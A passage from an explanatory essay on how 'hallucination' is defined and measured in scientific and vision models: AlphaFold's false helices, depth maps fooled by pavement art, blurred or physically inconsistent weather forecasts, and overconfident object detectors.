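Their main theorem holds for any measure of error and nearly any measure of realism. Whenever the input leaves the true image uncertain, there is a limit beyond which a method can improve its error or its realism only by making the other worse. For squared error, they also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. A method that samples from the true images compatible with its input achieves perfect realism with exactly twice the minimum error. Sometimes another method can achieve it with less, but not in the atom example, because the input there contains no information.

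There are also compromises. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula, from work by Freirich and colleagues in 2021, for the smallest squared error D possible at a given distance P from perfect realism:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the smallest error possible at any level of realism, and P* is how far the method that achieves it is from perfect realism. In the atom example, both equal 1. Perfect realism (P = 0) gives an error of 2, as before. A model halfway between the two (P = ½) predicts +½ or −½ at random, with an error of 1.25. These positions are still impossible, but they are closer to real ones.

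Blau and Michaeli saw the same pattern when they compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs. None combined very low error with very high realism. The most realistic programs had nearly twice the mean squared error of the most accurate ones.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, apply this reasoning to hallucinations, which they define as "realistic-looking details that do not exist in the ground truth images". They measure uncertainty by the spread of a method's errors, using entropy power, which equals the variance for a bell curve. If the true value follows a bell curve with variance 1, always answering with the average gives errors with variance 1. Sampling the answer from the same curve gives errors with variance 2, because the answer now also varies, independently of the truth. Cohen and colleagues prove that a perfectly realistic method always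 has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

The theorem concerns the spread of errors, not the number of false details. The paper's evidence for a connection with hallucination comes from experiments in filling in missing parts of images, where the more realistic programs also invented more. Even so, the theorem shows that better training alone cannot make a model's outputs both perfectly realistic and as accurate as possible when the input is incomplete. Blau and Michaeli suggest that medical imaging may need to favour accuracy. That also carries a risk, since averaging can blur a small lesion out of the picture.

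### How AlphaFold 3's developers reduced the problem

Abramson and colleagues kept the sampling and added three safeguards.

The first was cross-distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to the training data. Disordered regions usually appear in these structures as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce the same loops. In the atom example, this is like adding 0 to the training data so that the sampler will sometimes output 0. The loops aren't accurate pictures of a moving chain either, but biologists know not to take them literally.

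The second safeguard was to produce several candidates and choose the best. AlphaFold 3 normally makes 25 structures, five from each of five random seeds (numbers that set the random choices). It ranks them by its own estimate of their accuracy, with a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for more surface exposed to the surrounding fluid, which favours loose loops over compact folds. The bonus can help only if at least one candidate has loops in the right place.

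The third was a confidence score for each atom, the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT). A separate part of the network learns to predict how well the distances between nearby atoms will match those in the experimental structure. The score runs from 0 to 100, and biologists usually treat anything above 70 as confident. A low score doesn't remove a false helix, but people can use it to recognize that the helix is unreliable.

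The evidence that these safeguards work is uneven. Abramson and colleagues report that cross-distillation "greatly reduced" hallucination, but their text gives no rate before or after. They illustrate the change with predictions of one disordered protein, made with and without the extra training data. They also tested how well exposed surface and pLDDT identify disorder in 151 proteins (46,093 amino acids in total). This tests whether the program can recognise disordered regions, which isn't quite the same as counting false helices.

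There is less evidence for the ranking. Generating more candidates, up to 1,000 seeds, clearly improved the top-ranked predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets, but did not improve predictions for other kinds of molecule as much. The experiment also did not measure false structure in disordered regions.

The confidence score, pLDDT, has more support. *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute, describes hallucinations as "quite rare" and says the affected regions usually score well below 50. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) tested how well pLDDT identifies disorder in single proteins. The correlation between prediction and truth was 0.693 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which matched AlphaFold 2. The results for groups of proteins were less predictable.

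AlphaFold 3 typically gives its hallucinated structures low confidence scores, even though the drawings look definite. A model can therefore fabricate without being miscalibrated. Definitions of hallucination that require confidence, such as Chrystal China's, would be hard to apply to this case.

In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 largely disordered proteins and classed 22% of the amino acids as hallucinations, a much more alarming figure. But they looked only at the confidence scores (pLDDT), not at the structures. They counted a score above 70 as a prediction of order and one below 70 as a prediction of disorder, and classed most mismatches with a database of experimental results as hallucinations. This rule treats a false helix with a score of 40 as a correct prediction of disorder, though it is what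 Abramson and colleagues mean by hallucination. It also treats a correctly drawn fold with a score of 65 as a hallucination. The 22% therefore measures how often the confidence score disagrees with the database. Gopalan and Narayanan themselves say that the cutoff needs revision.

### Rathkopf's definition

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf uses AlphaFold 3 as a main example in defining hallucination for scientific models. According to Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, an output of a generative model is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

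1. It misrepresents the thing it is about, given the standard way of interpreting outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is unintended, unlike the deliberate simplifications that scientists use to make a problem manageable.
3. The error comes from the model's own generative activity, and not from mistakes in the training data or the input.

AlphaFold 3's false helices meet all three. Biologists read the drawing as the shape of the molecule, nobody put the helix there to simplify the problem, and the program did not copy it from a faulty record. The third condition also excludes sensor artefacts. A helix remains a hallucination even if a low pLDDT prevents anyone from believing it, because the definition does not require that the output mislead people. (Rathkopf's other main example is SEEDS, a weather model that also samples.)

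Rathkopf developed this definition partly in opposition to one by Aithal and colleagues (2025), who studied small diffusion models. As he describes it, they count an output x as a hallucination when it would hardly ever occur in the real data, that is, when q(x) ≤ ε, where q is the probability density of the real data and ε is a small threshold. They trace such outputs to the network's tendency to smooth over gaps between groups of real examples, which can produce a hand halfway between two possible hands. They also filtered out 95% of hallucinations in their experiments.

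Rathkopf objects that a scientific model is supposed to find things that are not in its training data. An output that falls between known examples might be an error or a discovery, and a filter based on density could throw out both. He thinks outputs should be judged against the thing the scientist is studying, since the data are only evidence about it.

This objection is strongest if q describes the training data. If q describes everything that really exists, a newly discovered kind of protein would not have zero density, though in practice nobody could calculate q. Another difficulty is that if the atom in the earlier example is really at −1 and the sampler outputs +1, this is not a hallucination under the density definition, because +1 is a common position, while the regressor's 0 is one, because it never occurs. Applied to proteins, the definition would tend to flag barbed wire but miss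 a realistic helix in the wrong place. It suits models that generate pictures of hands in general better than models meant to describe a particular protein.

### Should a false AlphaFold 2 structure count?

Rathkopf limits his definition to generative models because their outputs, unlike a classifier's label, have many parts. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and no training set could include the structure of each. The model has to fill in what the data don't cover, and some of what it fills in will be wrong. The parts of a predicted structure may fit together well enough locally to hide that the whole is wrong.

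But his definition of a generative model also requires sampling, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't do. The model can still produce convincing false structures. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) began with a human protein whose sequence contains many repeats. When they scrambled the repeating part into a biologically meaningless sequence, AlphaFold 2 predicted a neat coil called a β-solenoid, with an average pLDDT of 90.3. It was less confident about the corresponding part of the natural protein, at 77.6.

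They then made up 78 sequences, each consisting of a random string of 5 to 30 amino acids repeated ten times. AlphaFold 2 predicted that 32 of them would fold into β-solenoids. Some of the predicted structures had negatively charged amino acids stacked in the core, where they would repel one another. A program that checks whether each amino acid suits its surroundings gave 20 of the 32 a lower score than any of seven real β-solenoids, and 16 of those 20 had a pLDDT above 70. Nobody has determined the true shapes of these artificial proteins, so the evidence against the predictions is indirect, but it is hard to believe that most of them are right.

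AlphaFold 3 produced even more β-solenoids from the same sequences, 44 in all, but with much lower confidence. Their average pLDDT was 60.9, compared with 76.7 for AlphaFold 2, and only two scored above 80, compared with 16 for AlphaFold 2.

The atom example suggests why. A regressor that wrongly gives +1 a probability of 95% outputs 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is close to a real position. Its outputs look realistic only when it is nearly certain, so its convincing errors tend to be confident. A sampler can produce realistic outputs at any level of confidence. On these artificial proteins, AlphaFold 2 seems to have combined fabrication with miscalibration. The cause was probably extrapolation, since random strings repeated perfectly are unlike most natural proteins.

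Some of the compact structures that AlphaFold 2 predicts for disordered regions are real. Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023) found that it predicts structures with high confidence for nearly 15% of human disordered regions. For some regions that fold only under certain conditions, such as when they bind to another molecule, the prediction often matched the folded form. Such a structure is wrong for the protein on its own, but it is not a fabrication, because the protein does take that shape under the right conditions.

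The β-solenoids are a harder case for Rathkopf. Suppose both programs predicted identical false β-solenoids for the same sequence. Both structures would meet all three of his conditions, but only AlphaFold 3's would be a hallucination, because only AlphaFold 3 samples. A biologist would need the same experiment to show that either one was false.

Sampling makes some practical difference, because it can expose a false structure that changes from one run to the next, while a regressor provides no such clue. But the test isn't dependable, since a false structure can also recur across runs, as the ten closed predictions for cereblon show. Rathkopf also bases the limit on the outputs being rich and structured, not on sampling, and AlphaFold 2's output, with a position for every atom, is as rich as AlphaFold 3's.

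If richness is what matters, the definition should cover any model with a detailed output, whether or not it samples. It would include the false structures that the U-Net added to children's brain scans and the wrong eyebrows in Baker and Kanade's enlarged faces. It would still exclude a classifier's error, such as mistaking a coat for a person.

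## Depth maps and weather forecasts: the word applied to regressors

Estimating distance from a single photograph is a good test of whether hallucination depends on sampling, because engineers have built both regressors and generative models for the task. Both return a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel. Robots and driver-assistance systems can use these maps to find obstacles.

A photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine these distances. A toy car close to the camera and a real car far away can cover the same pixels, so the program has to rely on a prior learned from other pictures. Street artists exploit the same ambiguity when they chalk a pit onto flat pavement, and the pit can appear in the depth map.

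### False pits in flat pavement

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of art that creates an illusion of depth, including pavement drawings, murals and large advertisements. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects on top of it. They took four random crops from each photograph to make 1,872 pairs of a full view and a crop. They define 3D hallucination as "predicting depth variations on geometrically flat or low-curvature surfaces". Taken literally, this definition includes a correct depth map of a flat road, since the far end of the road is farther away. Their scoring avoids this problem by measuring how sharply the predicted surface bends.

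For three neighbouring values a, b and c in the depth map, the bend is |a − 2b + c|. If a line of pixels has the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the surface is straight and every bend is zero. If the values are 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, the bends are 1, 2 and 1. The team rescales the values inside each outlined region to a common range and adds up the largest 10% of the bends, once for the full view and once for the crop. The Deviation Composite Score combines these two sums over all the pairs. If every pair had sums of 300 and 400, the score would be 2 × √(300² + 400²) = 1,000.

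Their other measure, the Confusion Composite Score, compares the average bend for the same patch of ground in the two views. It is zero if cropping away the surroundings doesn't change that average.

Neither score requires the true depth, so the team had to check that the scores respond to the art rather than the cropping. They used an AI image editor to remove the art from four of the scenes and compared 16 crops with and without it. The deviation score was about 861 with the illusion and 54 without it. Adding noise to the edited images raised their score to 65 at most. The gap is large, but four scenes are a small sample.

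Every model that the team tested produced false structure:

| Model | Type | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | Regressor | 495 |
| ZoeDepth | Regressor | 589 |
| Depth Pro | Regressor | 649 |
| MiDaS | Regressor | 670 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | Regressor | 995 |
| Marigold | Generative | 1,427 |
| DepthFM | Generative | 2,083 |

The two generative models have the highest scores in the table, but this is weak evidence that sampling made them worse. One outdoor version of Depth Anything V2, a regressor, scored 1,439, slightly above Marigold. The score also penalises sharpness. Depth Anything V2 scored about twice as high as its predecessor, and Nguyen and colleagues found that on difficult pictures it drew the same kind of false structure with crisper edges. The largest outdoor version improved its score partly by covering the illusion with a smooth patch that did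 not follow the real surface. Because of the rescaling, the score measures the shape of a false structure but not its size, so a one-centimetre ripple on a wall facing the camera could score as high as a pit a metre deep.

Even so, regressors do predict convincing pits where there are none. As with AlphaFold 2's false coils, this is probably because the prior strongly favours one answer. In ordinary photographs, this kind of shading probably comes from a real hole much more often than from chalk. Here too, a definition that requires sampling would count Marigold's pit as a hallucination but exclude an identical one from Depth Anything.

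The same remedy worked on both kinds of model. Nguyen and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters to Depth Anything V2 and trained it to flatten the outlined regions while matching its earlier output everywhere else. Its deviation score fell from 995 to 59. A similar procedure cut ZoeDepth's score by 43% and Marigold's by 44%. The fault therefore seems to come largely from what the models had learned about pictures, which training can change whether or not a model produces its output by sampling. However, a model trained to flatten striking patterns on roads might also flatten a real hazard, and the team has not yet tested the remedy on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

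### Hallucination or illusion?

People also see depth in these pictures, which is why artists paint them. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same failure in nearly 3,000 scenes and called it an illusion. They observe that programs that estimate depth from one image rely on cues that can mislead them "much like the human visual system".

"Illusion" is the better word here, because the chalk is there and the camera recorded it correctly, but the program misinterpreted it. The DREAM report reserves "illusion" for the same kind of error in medical scans. The pit is also hard to call a fabrication, because the input supports the false answer. The artist designed the drawing to look like a pit, and a tight crop of it may look just like a photograph of a real one. The case is closer to the mannequin in the security camera example, where an unfamiliar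 object resembled a familiar one.

The comparison with people has limits. A person can see the pit and still know that the pavement is flat, but a depth program has no separate information about the pavement unless engineers supply it.

A second camera can help distinguish a real pit from a painted one. Nearby points shift more than distant ones between two photographs taken side by side, so the bottom of a real pit shifts less than its rim, while a painted bottom shifts as flat pavement would. On the real scenes in Yao and colleagues' test, Depth Anything V2 misjudged this shift by an average of 5.81 pixels using one image, while RAFT-Stereo, which compares two, was off by 1.62. The retrained version of Depth Anything V2 reached 1.75 with one image. Two cameras don't remove every ambiguity, because glass and mirrors look different from different positions. On transparent objects in another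 collection, RAFT-Stereo's average error was 9.55 pixels, worse than Depth Anything V2's 7.19.

### Why weather models blur

The false pits are too definite, whereas weather regressors more often make predictions that are not definite enough. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, take a global grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and humidity and predict its values some hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days. Both models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based simulation.

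Suppose a storm will raise the wind speed by 30 metres per second at either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the storm at the wrong town counts as wrong twice, once for predicting a storm where none occurred and once for missing the real one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. As in the atom example, a model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, a half-strength storm at each town.

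Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute error instead, which can leave a storm out of the forecast entirely. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of three towns, predicting the full storm at one of them gives an average absolute error of 40 (zero a third of the time and 60 otherwise), while predicting no storm gives 30.

Something like this blurring happened in forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, compared forecasts made five and a half days ahead. A typhoon is usually stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Doksuri's central pressure was 944 hectopascals. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957, while Pangu-Weather predicted 986, which is a shallow low-pressure system. Bonavita works at ECMWF, so he was comparing an outside model with his own institution's, but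 blurring is well documented elsewhere.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, used a full year of ten-day forecasts to find the scale below which each model's predicted winds lose more than half their energy. For GraphCast, this scale grew from 320 kilometres after 12 hours to 1,127 kilometres after ten days, and for Pangu-Weather it grew from 269 to 505 kilometres. ECMWF's model stayed at 112 kilometres, the finest scale the test could measure. In another comparison, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), most models trained on squared error lost fine-scale energy, while one trained on a probabilistic score gained too much.

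Averaging over possible futures doesn't explain all of the blur. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the actual average of ECMWF's multiple forecasts. During the first day, that average kept nearly all its fine detail because the forecasts had not yet diverged much, but Pangu-Weather had already lost some.

A blurred forecast omits detail rather than fabricating it. Doksuri's disappearance is more like the erased lesion in a medical scan. Yet blurring can improve a model's score, and Bonavita attributes at least part of Pangu-Weather's advantage on standard accuracy measures to such peculiarities.

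### Do the forecasts break physical laws?

A physics-based model calculates the weather from equations for motion, mass and energy. A regressor learns only from examples, and its design need not prevent it from creating water out of nothing. Kasteleyn and colleagues found such errors in two regressors. Compared with ERA5, GraphCast's atmosphere gained about 0.18% of its water per day over ten days, and Pangu-Weather's lost 0.27%. The physics-based model lost 0.10%, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a neural network and a physics solver, gained only 0.02%.

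The evidence on the balance between wind and pressure is more mixed. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure and are faster where pressure changes more steeply, a pattern called geostrophic balance. Real winds depart from this balance somewhat, so winds in a realistic forecast should depart from it about as much. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's winds departed from it too little. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the paper that introduced NeuralGCM, reports errors in GraphCast that grow with the length of the forecast.

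Blurring may account for part of this. Departures from balance occur mostly at small scales, so removing fine detail makes winds look more balanced. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that two models, GraphCast and Aurora, were slightly closer to balance than ERA5, and that a third, ArchesWeather, was much closer. Most of the differences disappeared when the ERA5 data were smoothed to a similar degree. That test followed the data through the layers of each network, not through a ten-day forecast. Over ten days, Kasteleyn and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also broadly followed ERA5, ending with excess imbalances of about 2 metres per second, while another model, FuXi, reached nearly 29.

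Kasteleyn and colleagues also tested hydrostatic balance, which links the temperature of a layer of air to its thickness. The machine-learning models had smaller imbalances than ERA5 itself, which they take as a sign of smoothing, so a forecast can also be unrealistic because it obeys a physical law too closely.

### Accurate forecasts that count as hallucinations

Mahapatra and Raj (2026), in *PhysXAI*, propose the term "physical hallucination" for some of these failures. Their definition uses two quantities. One is the forecast's error, and the other is its residual for each physical law, which measures how badly the forecast violates that law. A forecast is a physical hallucination if, for at least one law, either of these is true:

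1. the residual is above the 95th percentile of the residuals in the training data, and the forecast's error is below the model's median error; or
2. the residual is above the 99.9th percentile, whatever the error.

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong country is therefore not a hallucination if its winds, pressures and temperatures fit together, while one that is nearly right everywhere can be a hallucination if they don't. Google Cloud, by contrast, applies the word to any incorrect result.

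Separating accuracy from consistency is useful, but the thresholds have odd effects. A forecast with a residual at the 99th percentile and an error just below the median counts as a hallucination. If its error rises above the median while the residual stays the same, the forecast is worse but no longer counts as one.

A more serious problem is that the definition can label real weather a hallucination. The threshold for each law is the 95th percentile of residuals in the training data, so 5% of the states in that data exceed it. With five laws and independent violations, 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, would exceed the threshold for at least one. A forecast that reproduced such a state exactly would have zero error and still count as a hallucination. The definition could also flag a blurred forecast because detail is missing, since one of its tests compares the energy at different scales with what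 theory predicts.

A similar idea appears in research on time series, which are measurements recorded over time, such as a greenhouse's temperature and humidity. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary (2025) study models that fill in missing values and define two types of hallucination. A hallucination is distributional if the given values and the model's answer together are out-of-distribution, and relational if together they break a known rule.

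Their example is a model that learns addition from pairs of numbers between 0 and 10. Given 21 and 22, it answers 43. This is correct, but it counts as a distributional hallucination because the training data contained no such numbers. Given 1 and 2, it answers 7, which is both a distributional and a relational hallucination. The distributional definition treats successful extrapolation as a fault, and Wichitwechkarn and colleagues consider the relational one more important. But the relational definition has the same gap as the PhysXAI definition. If a model has to forecast all three numbers and predicts 4, 5 and 9 when the truth is 1, 2 and 3, its forecast follows the addition rule even though every number is wrong.

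They tested three models on five datasets in which one variable was a known function of two others. They measured how far each model's answers broke this rule, relative to a crude method that always gives the average value. The two general-purpose models, MOMENT and TIMER, which give one fixed answer, scored 44.6% and 59.5%. A diffusion model, which samples, scored 15.3%. The team had trained the diffusion model on each dataset, but the other two had not been trained on any of them, so the scores don't show that sampling reduces hallucination. MOMENT also processes each variable separately, so it has no direct way to add two of them to get the third.

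### When a forecast describes only a possibility

Weather agencies estimate uncertainty by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 9 of 30 forecasts predict rain, that suggests a roughly 30% chance of rain. Each run takes a lot of computing power, so agencies usually limit themselves to 10 to 50.

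*SEEDS* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2023) presents a diffusion model that produces extra ensemble forecasts with little computation. It takes two forecasts from the 31-member American ensemble and generates hundreds more, each a global map of eight quantities on a given day. Because the model samples, its maps are not blurred as an average would be, and their fine-scale energy was close to that of real weather.

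The extra members can fall well outside the range of the two forecasts the model started from. A week before the extreme heat in Portugal on July 14, 2022, none of the 31 official forecasts for a point near Lisbon predicted temperatures as high as those that occurred. When Li and colleagues generated 16,384 members, some did. They discuss whether such additions are "hallucination or in-filling". For forecasts four to ten days ahead, they found that the generated ensemble matched the spread of the full American ensemble more closely than the two starting forecasts did. They conclude that the model plausibly fills gaps between the known forecasts using what it learned from 20 years of earlier ones.

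That result concerns the whole ensemble, and what would make a single member false is less obvious. If one member shows rain in Lisbon and the day is dry, the member was not wrong, because it described only one way the weather might go. Rathkopf answers that each member must be physically possible. His example is hydrostatic balance. Air expands as it warms, so a warm layer must be thicker than a cold one to produce the same drop in pressure. Between 850 and 500 hectopascals, a layer of air with an average temperature of 0°C is about 4,240 metres thick, and one at 10°C is about 155 metres thicker. A member that combined the higher temperature with the smaller thickness would show a state that the atmosphere doesn't take, except in small departures from balance.

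Rathkopf doesn't show that SEEDS produces such members, and checking would be difficult because the maps include temperature at only two heights, too few to calculate the layer's average temperature exactly.

Physical consistency may also be too weak a standard. An ordinary January map is physically consistent but would be an absurd forecast for Lisbon in July. An ensemble member should be a state that the atmosphere could actually reach from its present condition in the time available. Testing that would mean searching for a starting state, close to the observed one, from which a physics-based model produces the same map. SEEDS is meant to avoid this kind of heavy computation.

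A well-calibrated ensemble can still contain false members. To test calibration, Li and colleagues ranked the observed value among the members' predictions for the same place and day. In a calibrated ensemble, the observation falls equally often at every rank. By this test, SEEDS was better calibrated than the full American ensemble. But swapping the temperature maps among the members of a well-calibrated ensemble, while leaving the pressure maps in place, would make many members impossible without changing the test results for temperature or pressure. Li and colleagues made a comparison ensemble with a similar flaw by drawing the value at each grid point independently. It had suitable averages and spreads everywhere, but its maps contained no coherent weather systems.

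Rathkopf argues that a few false members do little harm as long as they are neither too common nor too similar, because each is only one of 512. This is true of common events, since five false members showing rain would raise a 30% chance only to about 31%. But forecasters want large ensembles mainly to estimate the risk of rare and dangerous weather. If a flood has a 1% chance, about five of the 512 members should show it, and five false ones would double the estimate.

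## Object detectors: confident labels for unfamiliar things

An object detector returns a list of the things it has found in a picture, and the list can be empty. Each entry has a box around part of the picture, a label such as "horse" and a score between 0 and 1. A regressor predicts the position and size of the box, and a classifier chooses the label from a fixed list of classes. The detector can add an entry for something that isn't there, which is a mistake a fraud detector can't make. It can also draw a box around a real object and give it the wrong label. Researchers have called both errors hallucination.

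### How YOLO chooses a label

YOLO is a widely used family of fast detectors. The first version, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*, divides a picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell proposes two boxes, making 98 in all, and gives each box a confidence. Each cell also outputs 20 class probabilities, one for each class on the list, on the assumption that the cell contains an object. The final score for a class is

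P(class | object) × P(object) × IOU

IOU, or intersection over union, measures how well the box fits. It is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect fit gives 1. Nobody knows the true box when the detector is in use, so the network predicts the product of the last two terms as a single number, the box's confidence. If the confidence is 0.8 and the probability of "horse" is 0.9, the horse score is 0.72. The program discards boxes whose scores fall below a chosen threshold.

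None of the 20 classes means "something else". Training adjusts the class probabilities only in cells that contain a listed object, so the network never learns what they should be for an unlisted one, such as an elephant. The box's confidence is supposed to be low for anything outside the list, but Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) found in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that it is high for many unlisted objects.

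*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version that works a little differently. At each location, it predicts four numbers for the box and a separate score for each listed class, and it returns at most 300 detections per picture. The class scores can all be low at once, which amounts to reporting nothing. The network has to learn when to do this from training pictures in which everything unlisted counts as background.

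Dhamija and colleagues argue that such training can't be enough, because no collection of pictures could include every kind of object. They tested detectors trained on 20 classes that did not include elephants. In a photograph of an elephant, one detector, Faster R-CNN, reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A one-unit classifier shows how an unfamiliar input can get a very high score. Suppose its only input is an animal's size, scaled so that the dogs in the training data are near −1 and the horses near +1. The unit multiplies the input by a weight of 2 and converts the result, z, into a confidence in "horse" with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

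For a typical horse, with input 1, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. For an elephant, with input 10, it is 1/(1 + e^(−20)), within about two billionths of 1. The classifier is more confident that the elephant is a horse than about any real horse, though the training data contained nothing of that size. Its confidence depends on how far the input is from 0, the boundary between dogs and horses, not on how closely the input resembles the training examples.

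Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that much larger networks behave in the same way. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into an outer region, where it stays. From then on, each class score changes linearly with the multiplier, and the score with the steepest upward slope exceeds the others by a growing margin.

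The network uses the softmax function to turn its class scores f₁, …, f_K into confidences. Its confidence in class k is e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r), where the sum runs over all K classes. If two classes have scores 3α and 2α, the confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 0.73 when α is 1 and 0.99995 when α is 10. By the theorem, for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is some α > 0 such that the network's confidence in one class is at least 1 − ε at the input αx. The only condition is that no two classes have scores with identical slopes within a region, and identical slopes would hardly ever occur in a trained network.

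Rescaling the scores, which can correct miscalibration on familiar inputs, doesn't solve this problem. Dividing z by 4 in the animal example lowers the confidence for the typical horse to 0.62, but the confidence for the elephant is still 0.993.

The theorem explains the elephant photograph only indirectly. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can multiply a picture by ever larger numbers, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. The theorem also depends on softmax, which makes the confidences add up to 1, whereas a detector with a separate sigmoid for each class could score every class near zero. The theorem does establish that a standard network has no built-in tendency to become less confident as inputs become less familiar.

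Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to training examples, give every class nearly equal confidence far from the training data. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding random noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) then introduced a method with a mathematical guarantee of low confidence far from the training data.

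Several other solutions followed. Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, were only a partial solution. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), their confidence can level off below 1 but still be too high, and the extension corrects this. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score exceeds all the others far from the data.

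These guarantees may not help much with the objects that detectors most often confuse. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) sorted unlisted objects by how closely they resembled listed ones. Foxes and zebras were "near" because the list included dogs and horses. Detectors mistook near objects for listed ones more often than they did far objects, which they were more likely to miss altogether. In the one-unit example, a zebra would be among the horses at about +1, where a guarantee about distant inputs has no effect.

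### How Wu and colleagues count hallucinations

Wu, He and colleagues (2025) call this problem "hallucination" in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*. They define it as out-of-distribution inputs leading to "confident yet nonsensical or irrelevant outputs", and also call it overconfident prediction. They measure it by running a detector on pictures that are supposed to contain no listed objects and counting the boxes that score above 0.25, of which there should ideally be none.

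The count doesn't quite match the definition. A score of 0.25 is not confident, and the average score on one of their test sets was only 0.46 before they retrained the detector. The count also can't show miscalibration, because the test leaves out the pictures where the detector's boxes could be right.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar pictures

Wu and colleagues found serious faults in a standard set of test pictures for this problem. The set tests detectors trained on either PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes, or BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The unfamiliar pictures come from two other collections, and no picture should contain an object from the classes the detector was trained on. If one does contain a car, a detector that correctly finds it is marked down for hallucinating.

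The team looked for such pictures by running a detector trained on more than 500 classes over the 1,852 test images from OpenImages, one of the collections. It found 220 familiar objects in 104 images. These made up 12.75% of all the objects the VOC detector had found in the set, and 13.77% of those the driving detector had found. The figures are estimates, since this detector also makes mistakes. But Montoya and colleagues found the same fault when they inspected the pictures by hand. Many showed people, or dining tables on which only the cutlery and food had labels.

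These errors made earlier methods look worse than they were. Many of those methods add a filter that rejects a box if the object in it seems unfamiliar. Researchers usually set the filter to keep 95% of the boxes on familiar pictures, then report the percentage of boxes on unfamiliar pictures that it also keeps. Wu and colleagues estimate that the mislabelled pictures raised this percentage by 9.85 points for VOC and 5.58 points for driving scenes.

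The familiar pictures have the opposite fault, because about 17% of the driving scenes and 9% of the VOC photographs contain at least one unlisted object, such as a camel. If the detector labels the camel a horse and the filter rejects that label, the test counts the correct rejection as an error. Researchers then have to make the filter more lenient to keep 95% of the boxes, so it lets through more false labels on unfamiliar pictures.

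A third problem is that the familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from different collections, so a filter can succeed by recognising the style of a collection. Lee, Park and Kang checked for this in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) by placing boxes on empty background. On such boxes, a filter that judges only objects should score about 50, the level of chance on a scale where 100 is perfect. SAFE, an existing filter, scored up to 44 points away from 50, and their own filter up to 23.5. They still used the standard pictures for their main results.

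### Retraining on lookalikes

Wu and colleagues built two new test sets of 1,000 pictures each, one with objects similar to the listed classes (Near) and one with very different objects or none at all (Far). They also tried to prevent false labels by training the detector further on its original pictures and about 2,000 new photographs of things that resemble listed classes but don't belong to them. The new photographs counted as background, so the training penalised any label the detector gave them.

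The table shows how many boxes YOLOv10 produced on each test set. The filter, called KNN, compares the network's internal description of each object with the closest descriptions of familiar objects.

| Detector's classes | Test set | Original | Filter only | Retrained | Retrained and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| VOC | Far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| Driving | Near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
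| Driving | Far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

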